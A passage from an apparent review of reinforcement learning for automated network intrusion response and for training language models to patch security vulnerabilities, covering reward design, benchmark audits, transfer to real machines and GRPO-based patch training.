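| Dense with action penalties | Standard CAGE 2 reward in MiniCAGE; similar penalties in Yawning Titan | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

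In MiniCAGE, "clean" means the attacker has not got beyond the user subnet, and the attacker wins outright by disrupting the operational server. In Yawning Titan, the attacker wins by taking every node.

In the Yawning Titan experiments, agents did clearly better when trained on sparse rewards that included a reward for a clean network. With 50 nodes, agents trained on the combined sparse reward allowed an average of 6.58 compromised nodes, compared with 16.06 for agents trained on the dense reward with action penalties. They also did better in the worst 5% of cases. The advantage does not depend on using positive numbers, because agents on a 10-node network did about as well when Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network scored 0 and anything else −1.

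The purely negative sparse reward failed because an improving defender rarely loses outright, so it has less and less to learn from. The positive version works partly because every episode starts with a clean network, so even an unskilled agent earns some reward at first. A defender trained to take over mid-intrusion would not have that advantage.

In MiniCAGE the evidence is mixed. On average, the sparse positive reward did only slightly better than the standard one, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Its worst cases were worse, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues still prefer the sparse policy because it kept the attacker mostly on user machines. The attacker gained full control of enterprise machines 1.3 times per episode, compared with about 22 times under the standard reward. Bates and colleagues suggest that more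 tuning might reduce the disruptions. But if keeping the factory running matters most, as the scenario implies, the standard reward produced the better defender.

Bates and colleagues also report that agents trained with sparse rewards used Restore less, even though nothing penalized its use. In MiniCAGE, agents with the sparse positive reward restored a machine in 66 of 100 steps, compared with 86 for the standard reward. Either rate would be intolerably disruptive in an office. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, the sparse positive agents used Restore in all 100 steps. The score counts only compromised nodes, so constant restoring did not worsen it. Using a sparse reward avoids setting the wrong penalty for disruption, but it leaves disruption unpenalized.

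### Splitting the decision

The number of actions a defender can take grows with the network. On the 61-machine version of CAGE 2 in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, the defender chooses from 673 actions and has to try each one often enough to learn its effect.

Hierarchical policies split each decision into levels. An upper policy might choose a machine and a lower one the action to take there, which in CAGE 2 would leave at most 13 options at each level. In other designs, the upper policy chooses among specialists, each trained for a different situation. CARDIFF, which Le and Stadler describe as the top entry on the CAGE 2 leaderboard, combines PPO with a hierarchy. However, the lower policy cannot make up for a wrong choice by the upper one. Nyberg and Johnson also cite work by Wolk and colleagues in which an ensemble of PPO agents outperformed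 a hierarchical version.

CAGE 4 divides the network among five defenders, which keeps each agent's list of actions short, but their shared reward makes it harder to tell whose actions raised or lowered it. An agent that defends its own zone perfectly still loses points when another zone is compromised, and that penalty adds noise to its training signal. The agents also learn at the same time, so each has to adapt to teammates whose behavior keeps changing.

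Dudman and Bull rewarded each agent based on the number of attacker sessions and the reliability of services in its own part of the network, with operational machines counting double. This made it clearer which agent had earned a reward, but it left out whether users could reach services elsewhere. Ordinary PPO agents that trained on these local rewards and waited for each action to finish did hardly better than agents that did nothing. They restored machines and blocked traffic more than agents trained on the shared reward, presumably because the local rewards had no explicit penalty for either. The local rewards helped only when Dudman and Bull combined them with a different kind of policy.

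### Policies for networks of any size

An ordinary policy network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. If a company adds ten laptops, its defender has no inputs for the new laptops' alerts and no outputs for acting on those laptops, so someone has to build and train a new network. Nyberg and Johnson's policy has this limitation, and its performance also fell as the attack graph grew.

Dudman and Bull handle networks of different sizes with a graph neural network, which applies the same calculation to every machine and its connections. Their program turns the observation into a graph of subnets and hosts, passes it through two graph layers, and adds up the results for all hosts. This produces a summary of 70 numbers, whether the network has 5 machines or 50. A standard PPO policy uses the summary to choose one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary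 code identifies that host.

The code ranks hosts by their alerts. Hosts with both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection come first, followed by those with only a suspicious process and then those with only a suspicious connection. If hosts tie, the code takes the first in the list. A single agent trained across all the zones could then defend each of them. It settled on a policy after about 300,000 steps, while some of the separately trained agents needed about a million. The graph-based agents also acted in only 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO agents.

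This design makes learning easier by taking some decisions away from the agent. The agent never learns which machine to act on, and the rule that chooses the machine treats a payroll database and a spare laptop alike if they raise the same alerts. Dudman and Bull say that CAGE 4's observations contain no information for setting better priorities, and that richer information would allow more advanced targeting. The agent also cannot block traffic between zones, so the design's flexibility comes with a narrower range of responses.

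### Estimating what the attacker controls

Alerts from a single time step are a poor guide to an intrusion that has been going on for an hour. In a POMDP, the agent can act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the network given everything the agent has seen and done. Calculating this belief exactly for CAGE 2 is impossible in practice because the network has around $10^{39}$ possible states, by Le and Stadler's estimate.

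The program approximates the belief with a particle filter, a collection of guesses about the true state. After each step, it picks one of the previous guesses at random, loads it into a copy of the simulator and repeats the defender's last action there. If the simulated alerts match the real ones, it keeps the resulting state as a new guess. Otherwise it discards the result. It repeats this process until the new collection is full, then draws one guess at random and gives it to a PPO policy as if it were the true state.

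Their agent learned faster than CARDIFF and scored clearly better against the wandering Meander attacker, but only slightly better or about the same against B-line. The larger gain against Meander makes sense, since its position is harder to infer from the latest alerts. The method needs a simulator during both training and deployment, and the simulator has to include the attacker's strategy. That strategy is a known script in CAGE 2, but on a company network the filter could consider only the kinds of attack that someone had already modeled.

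### Learning when to act

Another way to simplify the problem is to fix the order of the responses in advance and have the agent learn only their timing, as Hammar and Stadler (2021) do in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*. Optimal stopping is a branch of mathematics about choosing the best moment to take an irreversible step, such as selling an asset. Their defender can take up to three such steps. It can revoke user certificates, then block the addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged, and finally block all outside traffic, which stops both the intruder and the service.

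At each 30-second step, the defender sees the number of severe alerts, milder alerts and login attempts, and uses them to update a single probability, $b$, that an intrusion is under way. In the model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step. If the defender sees a burst of alerts that is ten times as likely during an intrusion as at other times, $b$ rises from 1% to about 9%. If the next two steps bring similar bursts, $b$ rises to 53% and then to 92%.

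With a single response available, the defender gains 1 point for each step of normal service, loses 10 points for each step of an intrusion, and receives 12.5 points for stopping one. The immediate benefit of stopping instead of continuing is therefore:

$$12.5\,b - (1 - 10\,b) = 22.5\,b - 1$$

This is positive once $b$ exceeds about 4%. But stopping also gives up all future service, so the best threshold is higher. Hammar and Stadler prove that there is an optimal policy in which the defender acts when $b$ reaches a certain value and otherwise waits. With several responses, there is a threshold for each, provided that higher alert counts are relatively more likely during an intrusion. The thresholds never fall as the defender uses up its responses, so the defender can revoke certificates on moderate suspicion but must be at least as certain before it shuts the gateway.

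Training then has to find at most three numbers instead of thousands. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, T-SPSA, nudges each threshold randomly up or down and runs one episode. It then runs a second episode with every nudge reversed and moves the thresholds in the direction that scored better. They based the simulator on about a week of measurements (21,000 steps) from an emulated network of 31 components. Both T-SPSA and PPO came close to the best possible result within an hour of training, but T-SPSA got there considerably faster. Hammar and Stadler's earlier paper, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), had found that policies learned by more general methods could also be written as thresholds.

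A person can easily read and check the thresholds, unlike the weights of a neural network. But the thresholds are only as reliable as the alerts. Two of the three simulated attackers triggered few alerts, and against them the defender was more likely to act before any intrusion had begun. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their attacker follows a fixed script and that the agent learns when to act but not what to do. The method fits an organization that already has an agreed sequence of responses, but it would not help a defender decide which of 13 machines to restore.

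### Language models as teachers

The reward in CAGE 2 reflects the condition of the whole network, so early in training it provides little information about whether a particular action made sense. *Ask the Expert* adds hints from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Whenever the attacker takes over another machine, the program stores a short description of the situation. After 20 training batches, and every ten batches after that, it sends the language model up to 20 recent descriptions, at most three per machine. The model recommends analyzing, cleaning or restoring particular machines, and the program discards any other answer.

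The agent earns a bonus of at most 0.01 points when its own choice of action matches the language model's advice. CAGE 2 deducts ten times as much for a single compromised user machine, so bad advice can do only limited harm. The language model never chooses an action, and it is consulted only about 13 times in a full run of 300,000 steps.

The hints mainly speed up learning. On CAGE 2 after 100,000 steps, the agent's average loss against B-line was 61 points, compared with 90 for plain PPO. By the end of training, the gap was less than 4 points against B-line and less than 2 against Meander. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the language model. Under a rule the researchers wrote themselves, the program awards the full bonus for restoring a newly compromised machine when the model does not mention it. They compared their method with plain PPO and with potential-based shaping,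 which rewards improvements in a threat score. A version with the same bonuses but no language model would have been a more useful comparison.

### Language models as trained defenders

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to be the defender. The model can read logs and write commands directly, so nobody has to summarize each machine in a few bits. But the range of possible actions becomes enormous, and many of them are not valid commands.

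A student project at Stanford University trained a defender and an attacker against each other on four servers in software containers. Each side combined a small policy, which picked a server and a tool, with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote the command. PPO updated both. The defender gained points for closing vulnerabilities and lost them if a required service went down. The students added a small bonus for commands that ran properly, because without it the model's output soon degenerated into malformed text.

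After training, 76% of the defender's commands were valid, up from 51% for the untrained model. Over the whole run, the defender disabled anonymous file access, tightened permissions and removed vulnerable web scripts. But within a single episode, it tended to repeat its most reliable fix, and it did not fix a wider range of flaws than the untrained model. In one episode, it kept deleting web scripts while the attacker logged in with stolen credentials. The hierarchy may have made this worse, because the small policy often switched to a different server before the model had finished work on the last one.

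These results come from one short training run per configuration, so they are an early indication at best. They show that reinforcement learning can teach a modest language model to issue working commands, but the project offers little evidence that its defender learned the harder skill of choosing the right command during an intrusion.

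## How learned defenders perform beyond their training

Researchers usually test a learned defender in the simulator where it trained, often against the same scripted attacker. The resulting score shows whether training worked, but not how well the defender would perform on an unfamiliar network or against an unfamiliar intruder. CAGE 4 is a partial exception because it generates a different network for every episode.

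### Rules and learning in CAGE 4

In CAGE 4, defenders lose points when user tasks fail, services are unreachable or the attacker disrupts critical systems. The published score is the average total per episode, typically over 100 episodes, and closer to 0 is better. In tests by Rice and colleagues, a team of defenders that did nothing averaged −6,593.

An entry built on hand-written rules won the original contest in 2024. Silva (2026) reports in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* that the best rule-based entry averaged −113 and the best learning entry −193. The best learning entry, KEEP, finished fifth of 14, behind four rule-based entries. Its design comes from *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025). Like Dudman and Bull's agent, KEEP applies the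 same calculation to every machine in a graph of the network, but it also learns which machine to act on and when to block traffic.

Silva attributes the rules' success to knowledge that people could write down, such as which actions are valid, which alerts to ignore, when a mission phase calls for blocking traffic, and when a machine is worth restoring. Someone who has read the scenario can write a line or two of code that disconnects an operational zone at the start of its mission, while a learning agent has to discover that rule from a reward it shares with four teammates. King and colleagues report that the contest's organizers mainly blamed the other learning agents' inability to adapt to a network that changed every episode. Silva's experiments suggest that intervening too often also hurts performance. Silva's agents trained on reward alone averaged between 311 and 430 Restore actions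 per episode, far above the limit of 50 that Silva set for acceptable downtime.

A later system narrowed the gap by combining rules with learning. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) divides the work into sub-tasks, such as investigating alerts and recovering machines, and trains a policy for each. In one version, H-MARL Expert, a rule based on expert knowledge selects which policy acts. This version averaged −129.53, which would have placed third in the contest. Another version, which learns to choose among the policies, averaged −181.62, only slightly better than KEEP. Most of H-MARL Expert's advantage over KEEP therefore seems to come from the rule.

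### How much the scores can vary

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of CAGE 4 scores. They ran the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert and got averages of −191.34 and −131.34, close to the published figures. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the scores, but the audit shows that the scores depend heavily on details most papers leave out.

Chance strongly affects KEEP's scores. KEEP draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities, so it can respond differently to the same situation in two runs. Rice and colleagues repeated the same 100 episodes with new random draws and found that this sampling caused 88.9% of the variance in episode scores, while differences between the episodes' scenarios caused the rest. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points, and two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 15. The contest's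 top two entries were less than 5 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could be due to chance.

KEEP performs much worse without this randomness. When it always took its most probable action, its average score fell from −187 to −552 on the same episodes, nearly tripling its losses. This matters because an organization might prefer a defender that responds to the same alerts in the same way every time. Papers often do not report whether a score was produced with or without the randomness.

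The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore a defender orders, a penalty missing from the contest's published reward tables. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode, and the penalty makes up 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert orders about 37 per episode. On the same 100 episodes, H-MARL Expert scored about 51 points better than KEEP, and about 40 of those points came from its lower Restore penalties.

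The size of H-MARL Expert's lead depends on the penalty somebody chose for each Restore. If both defenders behaved the same way and the penalty were a tenth of a point, the lead would shrink from 51 points to about 15. Some penalty is reasonable, and H-MARL Expert's restraint in using Restore would matter to real users. A learning agent encounters the penalty in its training rewards, but someone writing rules from the contest's reward tables would not know about it.

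Training introduces even more variation than testing. Rice and colleagues repaired several faults in KEEP's released training program and trained the defender from scratch three times, changing only the random seed. The three versions averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. One was as good as the released version, and the other two were worse despite the same design and amount of training. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how quickly each one learned.

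These findings mean that when researchers train a new defender once and beat KEEP's published score by a few dozen points, the improvement could come from their method or from a lucky seed. Rice and colleagues also examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, including the contest's leaderboard. None gave all the details a reader needs for a fair comparison: the exact trained version, the random seeds and spread of scores, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. One table, from a paper on a system called HC-MARL, compares a team of seven defenders with teams of five and uses the weaker version of H-MARL as the rival.

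The larger differences remain after the audit. Both learned defenders are far better than no defense, the released version of H-MARL Expert outscores the released version of KEEP, and neither matches the contest winner's published score. The exact percentages apply only to these two defenders in CAGE 4. CAGE 2, for example, differs in that every action finishes in one step and the Restore penalty is part of the documented reward.

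### Unfamiliar networks

A defender may do well in training because it has memorized the network. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) tested for this by altering CAGE 2. Two of its scenarios change the order in which machines in two subnets appear in the defender's input, and another gives some machines new connections to a different subnet. Reordering leaves the network itself unchanged, but if a policy has learned to find the operational server at one position in its input, that position now holds another machine.

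King and colleagues shuffled every machine in the network. The scores of their two fully graph-based defenders changed by less than 2%. A third defender also processed the network as a graph, but then passed the results to an ordinary neural network in a fixed order. It had scored best of the three on the training network, but after the shuffle its average score fell to −1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random.

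In Yawning Titan, King and colleagues trained each defender on a single random network and then tested it on 50 new ones of the same size. On a scale where 1 means no machine was ever compromised, the type of policy used in KEEP scored 0.82 on networks of 10 machines, 0.56 on 20 and nearly 1.00 on 40. Two earlier defenders with fixed-size inputs scored between 0.17 and 0.30. King and colleagues suspect that the 40-machine network exposed the policy to more varied situations, while smaller networks led it to learn narrow strategies.

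Adding or removing one machine in CAGE 2 usually made little difference to the two graph-based policies, but both had trouble when King and colleagues added eight machines to the user subnet. The policy that scored higher on familiar network sizes also deteriorated faster on large networks. It combines information from the whole network before choosing an action, while the simpler policy uses only information from each machine's neighborhood. The best defender for a company's current network therefore may not be the best after the network expands.

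All these tests change the network but keep the simulator, so an alert still means the same thing and a response still has the same effect. A different simulator can change both. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) studied attack agents rather than defenders. Agents that won 99% of episodes in one simulator won only 47% in another, even with their observations and actions translated.

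### Unfamiliar attackers

King and colleagues also slowed down the two standard CAGE 2 attackers so that each skipped about half of its turns, which should have made them easier to defend against. CARDIFF, the top entry in that contest, has a specialist policy for each standard attacker and has to recognize which one it is facing. It chose the wrong specialist against one of the slower attackers, and in the worst case its score fell by 1,982%, or about 21 times as many points lost as before. The graph-based defender had scored slightly lower than CARDIFF against the original attackers, but against the slower ones it did about as well as before or better.

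The H-MARL paper reports that its method generalizes across different attacker behaviors. When Rice and colleagues tried a harsher scripted attacker, H-MARL Expert's average loss rose from 136 points to 843, and KEEP's rose from 187 to 1,116. Any defender would lose more points to a more destructive attacker, so the increase alone does not show that the policies broke down. But by Rice and colleagues' figures, a defender that followed a simple rule and knew exactly which machines the attacker controlled would have lost only about 275 points. Most of the damage was therefore avoidable in principle, although no real defender has that information.

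Scripted attackers follow the same instructions whatever the defender does. *Trident* (August 2026), by Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, provides a framework for testing defenders against an attacker that adapts to them. It covers two simulators, CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel, and defenders perform much worse in its tests than in the usual ones.

| Simulator | Defender | Average score, standard attacker | Average score, adaptive attacker |
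|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | KEEP, retrained | −202 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4 | H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 |
| CAGE 4 | A second version of H-MARL | −941 | −2,242 |
| CAGE 4 | Separately trained PPO agents | −171 | −1,717 |
| Cyberwheel | PPO agent | 4,575 | 36 |

Losses for the four CAGE 4 defenders rose by an average of 628% from their usual level. In Cyberwheel, where a good defender earns a positive score, the agent lost more than 99% of its reward.

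These drops are far too large to be the noise that Rice and colleagues measured. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight fixed attackers from the *Trident* framework. Its average scores against them ranged from −99 to −206, mostly better than its score against the standard attacker. Testing with a larger set of scripted attackers might therefore have missed the weakness.

The test does favor the attacker in one respect, because the attacker could adapt to each defender while the defenders stayed fixed. An intruder on a company network might get only one attempt against a defender they had never seen, so the size of the drop is a poor estimate of how much a typical intruder would reduce a defender's performance. The drop is better evidence that success against a standard script doesn't reliably predict success against a determined opponent.

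### From a simulator to running machines

The most informative test of transfer is the evaluation that Nyberg and colleagues published in September 2026. They ran it on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a network of virtual machines for exercises and experiments. The test network had 37 Windows and Linux machines for tasks such as ordering spare parts and paying salaries. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, about as long as it needed to reach its goals when nobody defended the network. In many episodes, simulated employees also sent email, opened files and used remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other people's machines.

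Nyberg and colleagues trained two graph-based PPO agents in a simulator for 2 million steps, varying the attacker, its starting point and the network's layout. One agent received perfectly accurate alerts. The other received noisy alerts, with a 1% chance of a false alarm for each possible attack step and a 1% chance that a real step went unreported. Neither agent trained further on the virtual machines.

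Nyberg and colleagues connected the agents to the real software by writing rules that translated the software's alerts into the attack steps used in the agents' simulator training. Every 30 seconds, a program collected new alerts, translated them and passed them to the agent, which could wait, shut down a machine, or block a machine's traffic to other subnets. When no attack was taking place, the false alarm rate was 1.7% per attack step at each decision, and 3.3% with simulated employees present. Even the agent trained with noise therefore faced more false alarms than it had in training.

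An outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender received a penalty equal to the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine the attacker controlled, plus the availability rating of each machine the defender had shut down. Blocking a machine's traffic carried half the penalty of shutting it down. Nyberg and colleagues compared the agents with a fixed rule that responded to every attack step it saw, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience in log analysis. They ran 134 episodes with the automated defenders, about 30 for each.

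The table gives average costs (lower is better) with simulated employees present. The focused attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Focused attacker: damage | Focused attacker: disruption by defender | Focused attacker: total | Exploring attacker: damage | Exploring attacker: disruption by defender | Exploring attacker: total |
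|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The agent trained with noise beat the fixed rule against both attackers, with and without simulated employees. The agent trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rule in all four conditions, and worse than no response at all. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the learned agents were more efficient overall than the rule, but their results support this only for the agent trained with noise. That agent's performance also varied widely against the exploring attacker, which in some episodes reached the employees' workstations.

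Both learned agents greatly reduced the damage from the exploring attacker. Most of their total penalty came from their own responses, many of them to false alarms. Against the focused attacker, adding simulated employees raised the total penalty by about 80% for the agent trained with noise and more than doubled it for the other agent and the rule. The human defenders caused only about a fifth as much disruption as the better agent. Only three people faced the focused attacker and two the exploring one, so their exact averages are unreliable, but each of the five had a lower total penalty than the average for the rule or either learned agent against the same attacker with employees present. Two of the three who faced the focused attacker still did worse than no response.

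Against the focused attacker, no automated defender did better than no response, because that attacker took over few valuable machines. This result depends on how much weight an organization gives to a compromised machine compared with an unavailable one. For the agent trained with noise to beat no response, damage would have to count about 25% more without simulated employees and about 3.4 times as much with them. A bank that feared data theft might accept more downtime to prevent it, but a hospital that needed its machines to stay available might not.

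Nyberg and colleagues also removed some of three specific machines at random before episodes, which had no significant effect on any defender's performance. This supports using graph-based policies, although removing at most three of 37 machines is a mild test.

Several of the practical failures would have been hard to find in a simulator:

- Some shutdown and blocking commands never ran, for instance because the monitoring software's queue was full, but the agent's records showed them as successful.
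- An early version of the blocking command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened there.
- Simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.
- In some early rounds the attacker malfunctioned, and the researchers gave the defenders credit for stopping it. They discovered the mistake only when they ran an episode with no response.
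- The machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software because of a setup error, so no defender could see or remove the attacker there.
- Alerts about attempts to reach other subnets never matched the corresponding attack step, so the agents missed all of them.

In the final experiments, the last two errors affected every automated defender. They make the absolute costs less reliable than the comparison between defenders.

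There is little other evidence on whether policies trained in a simulator work on running machines. Nyberg and colleagues found only a handful of earlier studies that tested learned responders on running machines, all with fewer than ten hosts and with policies tied to one network layout. One of them, by Iturbe and colleagues, used four hosts and had no users apart from the attacker. These studies trained their agents on the test networks, so they show that reinforcement learning can work with real software, but not that a policy will still work when moved from a simulator. KEEP has no comparable test, and King and colleagues acknowledge that turning its simple actions into real security rules would take further engineering.

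### What simulators are still good for

Simulators remain useful for developing and comparing ideas despite these poor transfer results, but their scores are weak grounds for deciding to deploy a defender. In the cyber-range evaluation, training with a little noise in the simulator reduced the agent's total penalty on running machines by 56% against the focused attacker and 40% against the exploring one. A simulator makes many such changes easy to try. But Nyberg and colleagues had to leave the simulator to learn how many false alarms the monitoring software would produce, and that no response was sometimes the better choice.

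Masukawa and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial testing exposes weaknesses and so gives researchers the opponents they need to train stronger defenders. This is plausible, since an agent cannot learn to resist attacks it never encounters, but *Trident* tests existing defenders and does not train a better one.

Rice and colleagues continued training KEEP against their harsher attacker in three separate runs. Its average score improved by 26 to 109 points, a modest gain for a defender that was losing more than 1,100 points. When they used a somewhat milder version of that attacker for both training and testing, one run improved by 70 points and the other two got worse, by 52 and 124 points. Each run used a single scripted attacker, so these results don't show whether training against many changing attackers would work better.

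Changing the training objective may also help. When Silva tested agents against an attacker that kept learning, those trained with explicit limits on disruption lost less performance in the worst case than a similar agent trained on reward alone. These tests also used the CAGE 4 simulation, so it is unknown whether the benefit would carry over to real machines.

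## How language models are trained to write security patches

A patching agent starts training as a language model that can already read and write code, whereas an intrusion-response agent starts by acting almost at random. Reinforcement learning therefore only has to change how the patching agent approaches a repair.

### One training task

A training task combines the vulnerable version of a project's code with a build script and a proof-of-concept input (PoC). *Reinforcement Building*, from the US standards agency NIST and Grenoble Alpes University, uses 153 such tasks from 59 open-source projects, drawn from a collection of flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. According to *ATLANTIS*, OSS-Fuzz projects already include build settings for several sanitizers and small test programs that feed inputs to particular parts of the code.

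The sandbox is usually a container, a lightweight system that trainers can create for one attempt and then delete. The container in *Reinforcement Building* blocks downloads because the vulnerabilities are public and the agent could otherwise download the developers' fix.

*Reinforcement Building* describes an attempt by Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, to fix a 2021 flaw in the media program GPAC. This was a test run, but training attempts have the same form. The crash report identified a line where the program tried to use a null pointer, which points to no data. The model correctly added a check there but missed another branch of the same block that used the same pointer. It then ran the PoC four times without rebuilding the program, so every crash came from the old version. Its next edits duplicated some code and broke the build. It stopped after 23 steps and reported that the crash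 persisted.

A scoring program then builds the submitted code in a fresh container and runs the PoC with the sanitizer on. The patch scores 1 if the program builds and the PoC no longer triggers the flaw, and 0 otherwise. Some benchmarks also require the project's ordinary tests to pass. The GPAC attempt scores 0, the same as if the agent had done nothing, so the score does not reflect the sensible first edit or the forgotten rebuild.

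The same patch also has to receive the same reward each time, which is hard to arrange. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 past build failures at LinkedIn and found that 40% of the fixes that had once worked no longer built, partly because outside libraries had changed. Fixing the library versions in place and turning off automatic updates recovered about a fifth of the failed fixes. Even then, the infrastructure sometimes failed for unrelated reasons, and the trained agent learned to rerun failed builds.

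### How GRPO compares attempts

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict how well an episode should go. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the prediction. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

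If the model attempts a patch 12 times and succeeds 3 times, the mean reward is 3/12 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$ = 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the commands and edits from the three successful attempts more likely and those from the other nine less likely.

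| Successes out of 12 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.276 | +3.32 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 11 | 0.917 | 0.276 | +0.30 | −3.32 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None occurred |

A single success on a hard task gets a large weight, so the model can learn from one lucky attempt. But if all 12 attempts fail or all 12 succeed, none is better than the average and the group provides no learning signal.

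The update itself resembles PPO's. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, write the objective as:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is PPO's probability ratio, calculated for a whole attempt instead of a single action. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. This penalty helps the model keep its general abilities while it is trained on one kind of task.

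Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt included ten pointless searches, training reinforces those searches along with the correct edit. This effect should average out over many groups, because pointless searches also appear in failed attempts, but it slows learning.

Groups in which every attempt fails are a serious problem for weak models. In *Reinforcement Building*, Gemma-4-E4B fixed about 2% of the training vulnerabilities before training. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 78% of groups of 12 would contain no success ($0.98^{12}$ = 0.78). The real share would be higher because some vulnerabilities are harder than others. For the larger Gemma-4-31B, which fixed 15% before training, the same calculation gives 14%.

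### Rewards for resembling a known fix

Trainers can get a learning signal from failed attempts by giving partial credit for patches that resemble the one human developers wrote. Comparing patches doesn't require running code in a sandbox, so trainers can use any recorded fix, including the many whose code no longer builds.

*SWE-RL*, a Meta project from February 2025, was an influential early example. It used ordinary bug fixes from GitHub rather than security patches specifically. A badly formatted answer earned a reward of −1, and any other answer earned between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the developers' patch. Wei and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 this way and tested it on 500 real bugs, giving it the relevant files. It fixed 34.8% of them, compared with 29.6% for a version that had learned from worked examples. The original model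 fixed 5.4%, but this is a poor baseline because 88% of its answers were in the wrong format.

Partial credit clearly helped. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact copies of the developers' patch, the average reward rose more slowly and was still only about zero at the end of training. The finished model fixed 29.0% of the bugs.

Text similarity is a poor measure of whether a patch is correct. Suppose the right fix is the line `if (id < LIMIT)`. Applied to this line alone, the comparison function from *SWE-RL* gives 0.97 to `if (id <= LIMIT)`, although that check accepts one value too many and may leave the flaw open. The function gives only 0.67 to the equivalent `if (LIMIT > id)`. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from exploring fixes that work equally well but look different.

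In *Vul-R2*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by using a second language model as a judge. The judge is given the developers' fix and assesses whether the new patch solves the vulnerability as well. The reward is −2 if the patch is rejected and 1 plus its similarity to the developers' fix if it is accepted. The patching model first trains on multiple-choice questions that mix the real fix with its own wrong answers, then on writing patches freely. The training algorithm is a variant of REINFORCE++ that normalizes rewards within a group, as GRPO does.

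Wen and colleagues, a Tencent-led team, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 435 flaws in C and C++ code, with ten candidate patches for each. Only patches identical to the developers' counted as correct. The model fixed 97 flaws after learning from worked examples, and reinforcement learning raised the total to 108. When the team replaced its two-stage training with GRPO, the total was 98, which erased nearly all of that gain. Without the worked examples, reinforcement learning raised the original model's total from 43 to 103. The two kinds of training therefore seem to teach many of the same skills, and reinforcement learning adds little after the worked examples.

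Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeCuRepair*, object that language models are unreliable judges of security because they often cannot tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Their own reward also relies on the developers' patch, but it compares more than the text:

$$R = \frac{\text{BLEU} + \text{Sim}_{\text{AST}} + \text{Sim}_{\text{DFG}} + \text{Sim}_{\text{CFG}}}{4}$$

BLEU measures overlap in wording. The other three terms compare the code's grammatical structure, how data moves through it, and the orders in which its statements can run. A patch that breaks the rules of the programming language earns 0. Training used GRPO with eight attempts per flaw. It began with fixes that change one or two places in a function and later added more complicated ones.

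Reinforcement learning raised the model's average CodeBLEU score from 29.6 to 36.1 out of 100 on one test set and from 25.9 to 31.3 on another. However, CodeBLEU measures how similar a patch is to a reference fix in wording and structure, which is much the same thing that training had rewarded. In a separate study, four experts compared 309 of the model's patches with the developers' fixes and judged 58% to be workable drafts, versus 50% for GPT-4o. The experts were also rating similarity, and nobody ran the patches to check whether they removed the flaws.

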